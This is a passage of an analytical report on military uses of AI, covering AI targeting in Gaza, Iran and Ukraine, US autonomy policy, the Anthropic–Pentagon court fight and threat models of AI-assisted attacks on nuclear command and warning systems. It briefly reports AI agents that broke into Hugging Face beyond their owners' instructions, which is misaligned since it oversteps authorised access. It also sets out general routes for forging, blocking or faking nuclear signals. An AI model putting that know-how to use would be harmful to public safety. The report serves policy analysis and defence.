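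If 100 of 1,000 proposed targets were wrong and reviewers behaved like those students, they would approve 65 of the 100, compared with 10 if they caught nine out of ten. The students weren't officers and nobody's life depended on their answers, so the rate among officers reviewing real targets could be very different. In a more military test published in 2024 by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 9,000 adults in nine countries were asked to identify aircraft with or without advice. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that training helps if it goes beyond a short introduction.

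In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified both jets as incoming missiles, and its operators had very little time to question the classifications.

### The United States and Israel at war

American officials say openly that they used Maven against Iran. Stanley told a conference in September that it had helped the military strike the 13,000 targets, and called the result "magic on the battlefield". Whitworth had said in March that by June Maven would send commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated", with no human involved in producing or distributing it. His statement was about reports, and doesn't mean that Maven would approve strikes.

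The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported in February 2026 that the US military had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Claude's role in the raid has not been made public.

Official and unofficial accounts differ much more for Israel. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said in 2023 that a target-generation system had produced 100 new targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, compared with the roughly 50 a year the army had found before. The army has confirmed that it uses a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites to attack.

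In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, described a second system, Lavender. They said it scored almost every man in Gaza on how closely his data resembled that of known militants, and marked up to 37,000 people as suspects early in the war that began in October 2023. The officers said the army knew that about 10% of the names were wrong, and that a reviewer might spend 20 seconds on each, mostly to check that the target was a man. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examine each target independently.

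Similar accounts from six officers are stronger evidence than one account, but outsiders can't check the 10% figure or find out how often a reviewer took longer. The Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) notes that civilian deaths rose sharply while Israel used American technology to track targets, which raised fears that the tools had contributed. The officers also said commanders had decided to accept many civilian deaths for each junior militant, a decision that a perfectly accurate program would not have changed.

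### Ukraine, Russia and China

Jamming is the main reason for putting AI on drones in Ukraine. CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. In most of these attacks, a pilot still picks the target and the software steers the drone on its final approach.

A few reports describe drones that went further. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that ten drones had lost their communications link and then found and attacked targets by themselves, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. Developers stand to gain from such stories, and Homeland Security News Wire treats this one as a claim. In July a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian air-defence commanders found an Nvidia chip and cameras in it but apparently no antenna for an operator, and concluded that it had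 guided itself. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but it doesn't prove that the drone chose its target. Someone could have entered coordinates before launch, with the cameras used only for navigation.

Russia also collects data on a large scale. Its forces were hitting about 300 targets a day in Ukraine with unmanned systems, according to CSIS research cited on SoylentNews, and the recordings feed two AI platforms, Platform-GNS and Avtomat. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for targets by itself and used a Chinese-made computer module. Most of this information comes from Ukraine, which can examine the wreckage but also has reasons to emphasise the threat.

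China's armed forces haven't fought a major war since 1979, so there is no wartime record of how they use AI. The evidence comes from military writing about "intelligentised" warfare, purchase notices, research papers and displays of equipment. Reuters reported in 2025 that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a vehicle that used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and could carry out support missions by itself at 50 km/h. It also reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed to have assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds with a DeepSeek-based system, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. No outsider has shown that the system's advice was sound. Chinese planners want the same tools as their American counterparts, but it isn't clear how many units have them.

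### Speed, mistakes and drone swarms

Faster targeting can save an army's own soldiers. A mobile launcher may fire and leave within minutes, so an air force that needs hours to approve a strike will hit an empty field. Supporters also expect AI to make fewer mistakes, since software doesn't get tired or frightened. People certainly make mistakes, but *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), which describes a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, argues for keeping human judgement.

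The strongest case for autonomy is defence against drone swarms. A drone detected 3 kilometres away and flying at 50 metres a second arrives in one minute. If 60 arrive together, the defenders have an average of one second for each, which is too little time for a person to approve every shot. The targets are machines, often over a base or ship, so the system is less likely to mistake civilians for targets than in an attack on a town, although a missed shot or falling wreckage can still kill someone. The US military wants these defences quickly. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a task-force spokesperson who would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

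There is little public evidence that AI has made strikes on people more accurate. In *Maven's dawn*, written for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) analysed the American military's early use of AI in Somalia. He found that civilian harm rose after the military introduced AI, and he found no evidence that AI had reduced it. AI may not have caused the increase, because the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017 and the military attacked more often. But the increase counts against the claim that AI alone would make strikes safer.

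AI weapons are also hard to test. Developers can test a fixed program on known scenes before anyone uses it, but an enemy will try to create unfamiliar ones. A weapon that keeps learning in the field is harder to test, because its behaviour can change afterwards and an enemy can deliberately feed it misleading data. It would then be hard to say whether the developer, the tester or the commander was responsible for a wrong strike. Humanitarian critics object more fundamentally that only a person should decide to kill another person, however accurate the machine is.

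The Pentagon has cut back some of its own checks. According to SoylentNews, the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, reported in March 2026 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had halved the staff of the office that tests weapons and closed the department's centre for protecting civilians.

### What American policy allows

The United States doesn't require a person to approve every attack by an autonomous weapon, though it is commonly believed to. Its main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once someone has activated it, it can select and attack targets without further human action. A drone that follows a target its pilot marked is only semi-autonomous.

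The US defence department's directive on autonomous weapons says they must let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". For a missile-defence gun, switching it on in the right place may be enough. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or mass attacks are exempt from the review, and the deputy secretary can waive it if there is an urgent military need. Since the 2026 defence act, the department has had to tell Congress about waivers, according to SoylentNews. The directive covers only weapons, so a system like Maven, which proposes targets to a person, falls largely outside it.

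In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The order came in a memorandum that replaced the previous administration's policy on AI in national security. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memorandum calls for AI to be reliable and controllable as well as quickly adopted. No finished replacement for 3000.09 appears to be public. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points out that writers still disagree about what "autonomous" should cover. The definition determines which weapons get a review.

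The US military is moving towards more autonomy. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах*, a Russian news report, describes a US military document from June that allows for AI that initiates actions under human supervision. According to the document, the speed of future wars and rivals' progress may require fully autonomous systems. On 30 September, Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The Army wants some autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by the 2028 financial year, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

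Congress is considering both support for military AI and limits on it. A Senate committee's defence bill would create a similar command, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the rules for AI weapons that senators have backed. Senator Elissa Slotkin has proposed a law that would bar autonomous weapons from killing without human authorisation. It would be much stricter than the directive.

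### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The Pentagon and Anthropic began arguing over permitted uses of Claude in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put it on another of its platforms. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its contract already allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

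Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He also thought AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

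The Pentagon argued that elected governments and the law already set limits, and that a supplier shouldn't add its own. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were understandable but that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Seventy-three minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

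The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is dangerous and the other that it is indispensable. The California court made this point on 27 August, when it ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The government first argued that Anthropic might interfere with Claude through a back door, but then conceded that the model was no riskier than any other whose workings are opaque. Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude or enforce its contract terms by technical means.

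The Washington appeals court applied a different law when it upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. The majority didn't doubt the company's good intentions but held that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

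The majority is right that a company can influence a model after delivery without having access to it, because it can train refusals in beforehand. The back-door argument misses this. An army that relies on such a model could discover a refusal in the middle of an operation. But this risk applies to every AI supplier, and the department could test for refusals or buy another model, as the California judge said it was free to do. Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to select human targets, and neither side has published tests that would settle the question.

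The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but doesn't bar it from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to any contractor (Channel NewsAsia, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case, because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018, but the Pentagon's designation stands until it does.

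## How nuclear command could be attacked with AI's help

No one is publicly known to have used AI to break into a nuclear command system. The closest incident in 2026 came in early July, when suspected Chinese operatives used open-source AI agents to attack government systems in Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons. ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI & Quantum Computing* (2026) reports that the attack also affected a nuclear safety agency, but that agency is a civilian regulator.

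The lack of a publicly known intrusion into nuclear command is only weak reassurance, because neither the victim nor the intruder would want to announce one. Attackers might make a government believe that missiles are coming, stop a real order from reaching the crews, or send the crews a false one. They might also start a crisis by accident if the targeted country finds them in its network and concludes that they are preparing a first strike.

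In *Hacking the Bomb* (2018), Andrew Futter of the University of Leicester separates attacks that disable nuclear weapons from attacks that cause someone to use them. He expects states to be more interested in disabling the weapons, which makes sense because a state that tricked its rival into launching could easily be the target.

### A false warning of attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data simulating an attack had got into the live warning system by mistake. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found nothing, and ended the alert within minutes.

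To do this on purpose, an attacker would need access to the warning system and data good enough to pass the same checks, and a leader would have to act before anyone found the fraud. The main technical safeguard is that assessors compare data from two different kinds of sensor. If infrared satellites and radars each gave a convincing false alarm for one random minute a month, the two would coincide about once in 3,500 years.

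That figure applies only to accidents, because an attacker can create false signals in both systems in the same minute. But the attacker would have to break into two systems with different equipment, or into the computers that combine their data. The false signals would also have to agree. If a satellite shows a launch from a certain place, the radars must show warheads where and when a real launch from there would put them. Officers can still telephone a radar site and ask what its own screens show.

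AI could help attackers break into nuclear command systems, although the agents tested so far do much worse on networks that someone is monitoring. It would help less with faking missile data, since ordinary software can calculate a missile's path.

AI makes a bigger difference outside the warning system, where an attacker doesn't have to break into anything. Erin Dumbacher worries in *Foreign Affairs* that a deepfake, a convincing fake video or recording, could persuade a leader that an enemy is about to strike first. A deepfake in 2022 showed Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms, and another in 2023 showed Vladimir Putin announcing full mobilisation. Dumbacher adds that President Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them.

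A President with ten minutes to judge an ambiguous warning will also consider what he believes about the enemy's intentions. If he has just watched a fake video of the enemy's leader announcing a war, he may find the warning easier to believe. The same video would probably do little on a quiet day. The best protection is to keep such material out of the assessment until someone has checked where it came from, which is difficult when it reaches the President directly.

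False intelligence can also come from a government's own AI. Business Today's *Ghosts in the machine* describes how a chatbot's invented claim about nuclear components on a Chinese ship nearly led to an American raid.

### An order that does not arrive

On 23 October 2010, launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles, a ninth of America's land-based missiles, for most of an hour. Investigators traced the fault to a badly fitted circuit card in an underground computer and found no sign of an attack. The Air Force said it could still have launched the missiles from an aircraft. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who spent decades studying nuclear command, was less reassured, because the crews could not have fired the missiles or seen whether someone else was trying to.

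The outage is evidence that one small fault can cut off many weapons at once, but a technician with a circuit card was already inside the bunker, so it doesn't show that a hacker could do the same. The outage also affected only one of several routes to the missiles.

To stop an order, an attacker has to block every route it could take. If each of five independent routes has a 10% chance of failing during an attack, the chance that all five fail is one in 100,000. If there is also a 1% chance of a fault that disables all five, such as a flaw in software they share, the chance that all five fail rises to about 1%.

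| Routes | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance with a 1% shared fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% |

With the shared fault, adding routes beyond the third makes almost no difference, so designers try to use different equipment on different routes. The percentages here are invented, but the same thing happens with any numbers of this kind.

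AI is most useful to an attacker here. It is good at searching code for flaws, and a flaw in a widely used component might affect several routes. AI agents could also attack many networks at once, which a small team of skilled hackers can't do. They wouldn't help against a radio that has no exploitable software, though an enemy could still jam it.

The length of time an attacker must block a launch order depends on the weapon. An hour might be enough against missiles in silos, if the attacker's warheads will land on them in 30 minutes. A submarine can stay hidden for weeks and fire later. British submarines also carry a handwritten letter in which the Prime Minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. An attacker who cut off one of these submarines would not know whether this had prevented a retaliatory strike.

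Blocking communications can also keep an order to stop from getting through. The Congressional Research Service lists ending nuclear operations as one purpose of the American command system. Bombers can turn back if the order reaches them, and crews need to hear about a ceasefire. An attacker who cut communications to gain an advantage could therefore prolong a war that both governments wanted to end.

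### A forged order

Encryption keeps an order secret, so an enemy who intercepts the radio signal can't tell whether the President has ordered an attack, changed the alert level or approved a test. If the enemy could read an attack order, he would know an attack was coming and might fire first. But he still couldn't forge an order that the crews would obey without defeating authentication.

A secret that both ends already have is a simpler way to authenticate a message than a digital signature. Suppose an office prints the same eight random letters on two cards, seals them, and sends one to headquarters and the other to a missile crew. Headquarters includes the letters in its order, and the crew opens its card to compare them. There are about 209 billion possible combinations, and a forger may get only one guess before somebody raises the alarm. Even a quantum computer couldn't calculate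 the letters, because they are random, so he would have to steal a card. The crew must also refuse to accept the same letters twice, or an enemy could record a real order and send it again.

The real formats are secret, but the American system is known to work on a similar principle. The NSA produces the code material, and crews keep sealed copies in safes that no one can open alone. Anyone who fooled a crew would still need the code that unlocks the weapon, and launching a land-based missile normally requires a second crew.

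Breaking public-key cryptography would not by itself let an attacker launch a weapon. Even if he could break every RSA and elliptic-curve key, he would still lack the letters on the card, the unlocking code and the crews' cooperation. Less is known about other countries. Some may rely more on digital signatures sent over a network, and not every nuclear state is known to put code locks on all its weapons. Weapons without these locks depend on the crew's checks to prevent an unauthorized launch.

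A crew that checks codes has no reason to trust a voice alone, even though AI can imitate a President's very well. AI could search stolen files for secrets, but it won't find a code that nobody has typed into a computer. The more realistic danger is that AI might help a foreign intelligence service identify and persuade an insider. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, says the agency in charge of US warheads started a programme against insider threats in 2014 and still hasn't fully implemented it.

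Congress stated in the 2025 defence act that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the validation of communication from command authorities". This is a statement of policy, so its effect depends on how the Pentagon applies it.

### Where broken signatures would do harm

Nuclear command also depends on a lot of ordinary software, much of which relies on public-key signatures. Software installed with a forged signature might drop messages on a communications terminal at a chosen moment, or alter what officers see on a warning computer.

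In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian hackers had slipped malicious code into an update of Orion, SolarWinds' program for managing networks. About 18,000 customers installed the update, including the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which makes and maintains American warheads. The Energy Department said the code had reached only business networks. The hackers didn't have to forge a digital signature, because they changed the program before SolarWinds signed it. An attacker who could forge signatures wouldn't need to break into the supplier, but would still have to get the update onto the customer's machine.

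Attackers can also get in through suppliers, even when the signatures are secure. GAO reported in 2022 that NNSA and its contractors did not consistently check their subcontractors' cybersecurity. A subcontractor that knows nothing about launch orders may still make a part for a weapon or for the machine that builds it.

Bases rely on other networks for power, cooling, weather data, spare parts and staff schedules. Disrupting these could slow a base down or force it to use backups during a crisis, but it wouldn't let an attacker fire a missile. An attacker might also learn how a system works by decrypting years of recorded messages between its contractors and using AI to help read them all.

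In *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2018), a paper for the London research institute Chatham House, Beyza Unal and Patricia Lewis worry as much about leaders losing confidence in their command systems as about the systems breaking. Leaders who suspect tampering can't fully trust the information they receive. They may ignore a real warning, or decide to use their weapons while they still can. A fairly small intrusion could have this effect, provided the victim finds it and can't tell how far it went.

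### An intrusion mistaken for an attack

Spying on a computer network and sabotaging it require much the same access. An intruder who can copy files can often delete them, and the defender may not know which the intruder plans to do. Ben Buchanan described this problem in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). If the intrusion is in a nuclear network, a government could mistake another's spying for preparation to destroy its weapons.

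Shared equipment makes this mistake easier. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces "entanglement". The US AEHF satellites, for example, carry messages for both. In a conventional war, an enemy would have good reason to attack one to cut off orders to American ships and aircraft. Even if the enemy had no interest in nuclear weapons, the Americans would see an attack on a satellite that also carries nuclear orders. The radar station has the same problem if it watches for both bombers and nuclear missiles, because an intruder who only wanted to hide bombers would also disable the missile warning.

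The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command or warning systems among those that might lead the United States to consider using nuclear weapons. This threat may deter deliberate attacks on these systems, but it can't deter an attacker who doesn't realise that a satellite is part of them.

Entanglement may be increasing. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon wants to use more commercial systems in nuclear command. Using them adds backups but also gives an enemy a reason to treat companies' satellites as nuclear targets. Shabbir (2026) gives a similar warning in *Hybridizing nuclear command, control and communications systems puts space infrastructure at risk*.

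Finding an intruder in the nuclear command network should alarm a government only moderately, because the rival may just be spying. Suppose a rival preparing a first strike would certainly break in, and one that only wanted to spy would succeed half the time. If both kinds of intruder were equally easy to detect, finding one would double the odds that the rival was preparing a strike rather than spying.

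| Chance of a planned strike, before the discovery | Spies get in | Chance after the discovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% (a quiet year) | 50% of the time | 0.2% |
| 10% (a severe crisis) | 50% of the time | 18% |
| 10% (a severe crisis) | 90% of the time | 11% |

The discovery means very little in a quiet year but more in a crisis, because the defender was already worried. The last row assumes that AI has made spying easier. The discovery again means little there, since almost any rival would have broken in by then. But easier spying also produces more intrusions, which give a frightened government more chances to misjudge one.

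Governments have been finding foreign spies in their systems for decades, and it is mildly encouraging that no such discovery is publicly known to have brought a country close to nuclear war. In 2008, for example, an infected flash drive spread malicious software into classified American military networks, and the United States treated the breach as espionage.

AI agents add the possibility, absent from these older cases, of an intrusion that their owners didn't intend. The agents that broke into Hugging Face went beyond what their owners had asked of them. An agent sent into a conventional military network might do the same and move into a nuclear network that shares equipment with it. Its owner would then have to convince the other side, during a crisis, that this was a mistake. A criminal or a third country using open-weight agents could cause the same confusion, and the victim might blame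 the wrong state.

Some intrusions could be preparation for an attack. American planners use the term "left of launch" for stopping a missile before it leaves the ground, including by hacking. In 2017 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had been using cyber and electronic attacks against North Korean missile tests, though nobody could say how many of the failures they had caused. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that AI is increasingly part of the systems for predicting a launch and finding what to disable. A rival who knows about such plans has more reason to suspect that an intrusion is preparation for an attack, and may be tempted to strike first.

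### How vulnerable the systems are

After watching the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into a Pentagon computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, Ronald Reagan asked his advisers whether it could happen. A week later they told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. Fraise's *Hacker la bombe ?* tells this story and argues that nuclear states are betting that their arsenals have no cyber flaw an enemy could exploit. He thinks models like Claude Mythos are making this a worse bet. He may overstate how much states assume, since designers expect some parts to fail and build backups for them, but backups protect less well if they all share the same flaw.

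In 2013, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that the United States could not be confident its critical military computers would work under attack from a top-level opponent. In exercises, the Pentagon's own test teams played the enemy and regularly defeated its systems with tools anyone could download. The board recommended protecting the nuclear forces first, along with enough conventional weapons to keep fighting. The National Interest's *A Cyber-Survivable Military* (2013) called the advice sensible. A later study by the board advised that new nuclear systems should not be "networked by default", according to Federal News Network.

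GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed tests of major weapons that were in development between 2012 and 2017, and found that nearly all had flaws serious enough to endanger their missions. Two testers took an hour to get into one system and a day to take full control of it. Another team made a message appear on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. The officials in charge believed their weapons were secure and dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic.

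GAO names none of the systems, so its findings can't show that any nuclear weapon is vulnerable. The tests also took place before the weapons entered service, when there was still time to fix some of the flaws. But the testers used fairly simple methods and did not test every programme, so they probably missed some flaws. Most of the testing is now about a decade old. Since then the Pentagon has paid more attention to the problem, and attackers have gained much better tools.

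Sceptics can point out that many nuclear systems aren't connected to the internet, so an AI agent can't attack them online. The software in nuclear systems is also secret, so an attacker can't search it for flaws as AISLE searched OpenSSL. Nor can the attacker rehearse on the real system without risking discovery.

Isolating a system from the internet makes it much harder to attack, but this has failed before. The Stuxnet program damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, which was not connected to the internet. When officials told GAO that isolation protected their systems, GAO replied that a weapon may connect to another system that is online, and that radio and radar receivers also let data in. Someone also has to bring in updates and spare parts. Isolated systems can be slow to repair, too. In one programme GAO looked at, staff were supposed to install fixes within 21 days,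 but testing a fix could take months.

Old equipment is another defence. Until 2019 the US Air Force used 8-inch floppy disks in a network for sending nuclear orders. Few hackers know such machines, which also have less software to attack. NNSA officials told GAO auditors that current warheads are so old that they contain little information technology at risk (*Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*, 2023).

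Old equipment can still be compromised, however. In the 1970s and 1980s Soviet agents hid bugs in 16 electric typewriters at American diplomatic posts in Moscow and Leningrad that recorded what people typed. The Americans found out only because a friendly intelligence service told them. The protection that older technology gives is also temporary, because newer warheads that may contain more digital parts are due to enter the stockpile after 2030. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that maintaining and modernising nuclear command would cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034.

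New equipment can be at least as safe as old equipment. Old parts eventually break, and engineers can build better encryption, monitoring and separation into new systems from the start, which is cheaper than adding them later. But NNSA is replacing the old technology before it fully understands the risks. In 2023 it was still trying to list the digital systems in its weapons and factories. GAO's current summary, in a copy from August 2026, still describes the work on cyber risks to specific weapons as at an early stage.

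The Pentagon must assess the cyber resilience of nuclear command every year, but it doesn't publish the results in a form outsiders can use. In January 2026 its inspector general opened an audit of how well the department protects the nuclear command systems at highest risk (Department of War Office of Inspector General, *Project Announcement*, 2026). No findings appear to be public yet.

Human checks are the sceptics' best argument that a forged launch order would fail, because several people would have to accept it and each has a physical code to compare. These checks are a weaker defence against a false warning, which people may have only minutes to assess, and weaker still against a blocked order, because crews can't check a message they never receive. Backup communication routes help most against a blocked order, as long as they don't share a flaw. A forged launch order therefore looks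 like the least likely of the four outcomes. A misread intrusion seems the most plausible, because the attacker only has to get in. These judgements are about the United States, which has spent the most on safeguards and published the most about them. They may be too optimistic for a country with fewer backups and less warning time.

### Fail-safe reviews and AI defenders

A fail-safe review is an independent examination of everything that could lead to the accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States held one in the early 1990s, led by the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick. In a defence act for 2022, Congress ordered another that covered weapons, command networks and warning systems, with particular attention to cyber risks. Because the reviewers can look across programmes, they may find flaws in the connection between two systems that each passed their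 own tests.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed state. Isabelle Williams, who wrote it, says AI undermines some assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that a system behaves largely as its designers intended and that testers can adequately check it. She also wants reviewers to look beyond the launch decision, because AI that sorts intelligence or proposes targets may influence a President long before anyone discusses using a weapon. Few of the people who build AI models understand nuclear operations.

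This proposal is sensible but has limits. A review covers a system only as it was on one date, and suppliers may change their AI models several times a year. Reviewers would have to repeat the work whenever an important model changed, or forbid changes without a new test. Most of the results will also stay secret, so a rival can't use them to judge whether the other side's weapons are safe. States could still tell each other that they have held a review and how they did it.

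Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that the Pentagon is adding AI to the cybersecurity of nuclear command, although nuclear uses are a low priority compared with planning and intelligence. They did not say how well the AI works.

Nuclear networks suit this kind of defence in some ways. The same few machines exchange the same types of message for years, so software that learns the normal pattern should detect unusual activity more easily than on an office network, where people install new programs every day. Models could also search the code for flaws before it goes into service, though they would have to run on classified computers if the code is secret.

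It is difficult to decide what a defensive AI should be allowed to do when it detects a possible intrusion. On a company network, it can disconnect a suspicious machine, and any mistake can be corrected later. On a nuclear network, that machine might be carrying an order, so a false alarm could block the order just as an attack would. An attacker who understood the software could even provoke it into cutting a link. It would be safer to let the software raise the alarm and have a person decide whether to disconnect anything, after checking that another route is working. However, a real intruder could spread during the delay. The software could still act by itself on machines that carry no orders or warnings, such as those that handle spare parts, where a mistaken disconnection is easier to undo.

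## AI inside nuclear warning and decisions

Governments are adding AI to their own systems, so it can affect a nuclear decision without anyone breaking into a network. It could interpret sensor data, advise leaders or trigger retaliation. If software mistakes a bright cloud for a rocket, several people still have a chance to notice the error before anyone gives an order, unless a machine can launch the weapons itself.

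### What states are doing

American early-warning systems already detect and track possible missile launches with some automation, and people then judge whether the threat is real. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several projects that would add AI. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to weed out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and point out connections analysts might miss. AI could also compare the infrared glow of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect that a sensor is failing.

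American officials have said less about using AI to advise leaders. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would help commanders but must never make nuclear decisions for them. No public document describes a model that proposes nuclear options to a President. But a President in a crisis will also rely on ordinary intelligence reports, which AI already helps to write. The United States has no known system that can launch nuclear weapons without a person.

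Russia has come closest to automating retaliation, with a Soviet-era system called Perimeter. In public, Russian missile commanders mostly discuss using AI to guard missile bases. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would have to steer itself across an ocean, but that doesn't mean a computer would decide to launch it.

China is building the sensors it would need to fire its missiles before incoming warheads land. The Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military describes satellites that can detect a launch within 90 seconds and get a warning to a command centre in three or four minutes. Chinese leaders would still have very little time to decide whether to fire, which is a reason to want AI, but there is no good public evidence of how much they use it for this.

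North Korea passed a law in 2022 under which a nuclear strike follows "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. The wording may mean only that officers have standing orders to fire.

### How people caught the false alarms

In the best-known false alarms of the Cold War, people avoided disaster by looking for evidence beyond the warning screen. In November 1979, simulated attack data caused a false alarm, and fighter aircraft and the President's emergency command plane (without the President) took off before officers checked the sensors directly.

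Early on 3 June 1980, screens at the headquarters of the American bomber force showed two incoming missiles, then 200. Crews started their engines. NORAD constantly sent other command posts messages that normally reported zero missiles, but a faulty 46-cent chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos. The screens at different command posts disagreed, and the numbers kept changing in ways that didn't fit a real attack. The officers again checked the sensors, which had detected no missiles.

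On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He reported a false alarm, though he later said he had been only about 50% sure. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

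AI would probably have helped in 1980, because software can easily detect that two screens disagree or that a count is changing erratically. The 1979 alarm would have been harder to identify as false, because developers have to train warning models largely on simulated attacks, and a tape of a simulated attack might closely match the training data. In 1983, its success would have depended on whether developers had included sunlit clouds in that data.

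These cases are weaker evidence for human judgement than they seem, since we can only study the alarms that someone caught in time. But they show that the people on duty needed a few minutes, a second source of data and the freedom to disbelieve the computer's warning.

The Soviet Union also had a computer program, VRYAN, that estimated how likely the United States was to strike first. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, write that the Soviets fed it selected data that tended to confirm their fears. Its biased results contributed to a scare in November 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during Able Archer, a NATO exercise.

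### How often an alarm is real

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. A warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years.

In ten million such days, the system would detect an average of 9.9 out of 10 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. About 1% of its alarms (9.9 out of roughly 1,010) would therefore be real.

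If AI cut the number of false alarms to 100, about 9% of alarms would be real (9.9 out of 109.9). This would be a large improvement, but most alarms would still be false. Detecting every attack instead of 99% of them would barely change the 9% figure.

The answer also depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm:

| Chance of attack that day | Alarm is real, with a false alarm one day in 10,000 | Alarm is real, with a false alarm one day in 100,000 |
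| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 99% |

A President who correctly thinks that war is close should therefore take an alarm much more seriously. But a President who believes the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 when it is really one in a million will think an alarm is 91% likely to be real, when the true figure is 1%.

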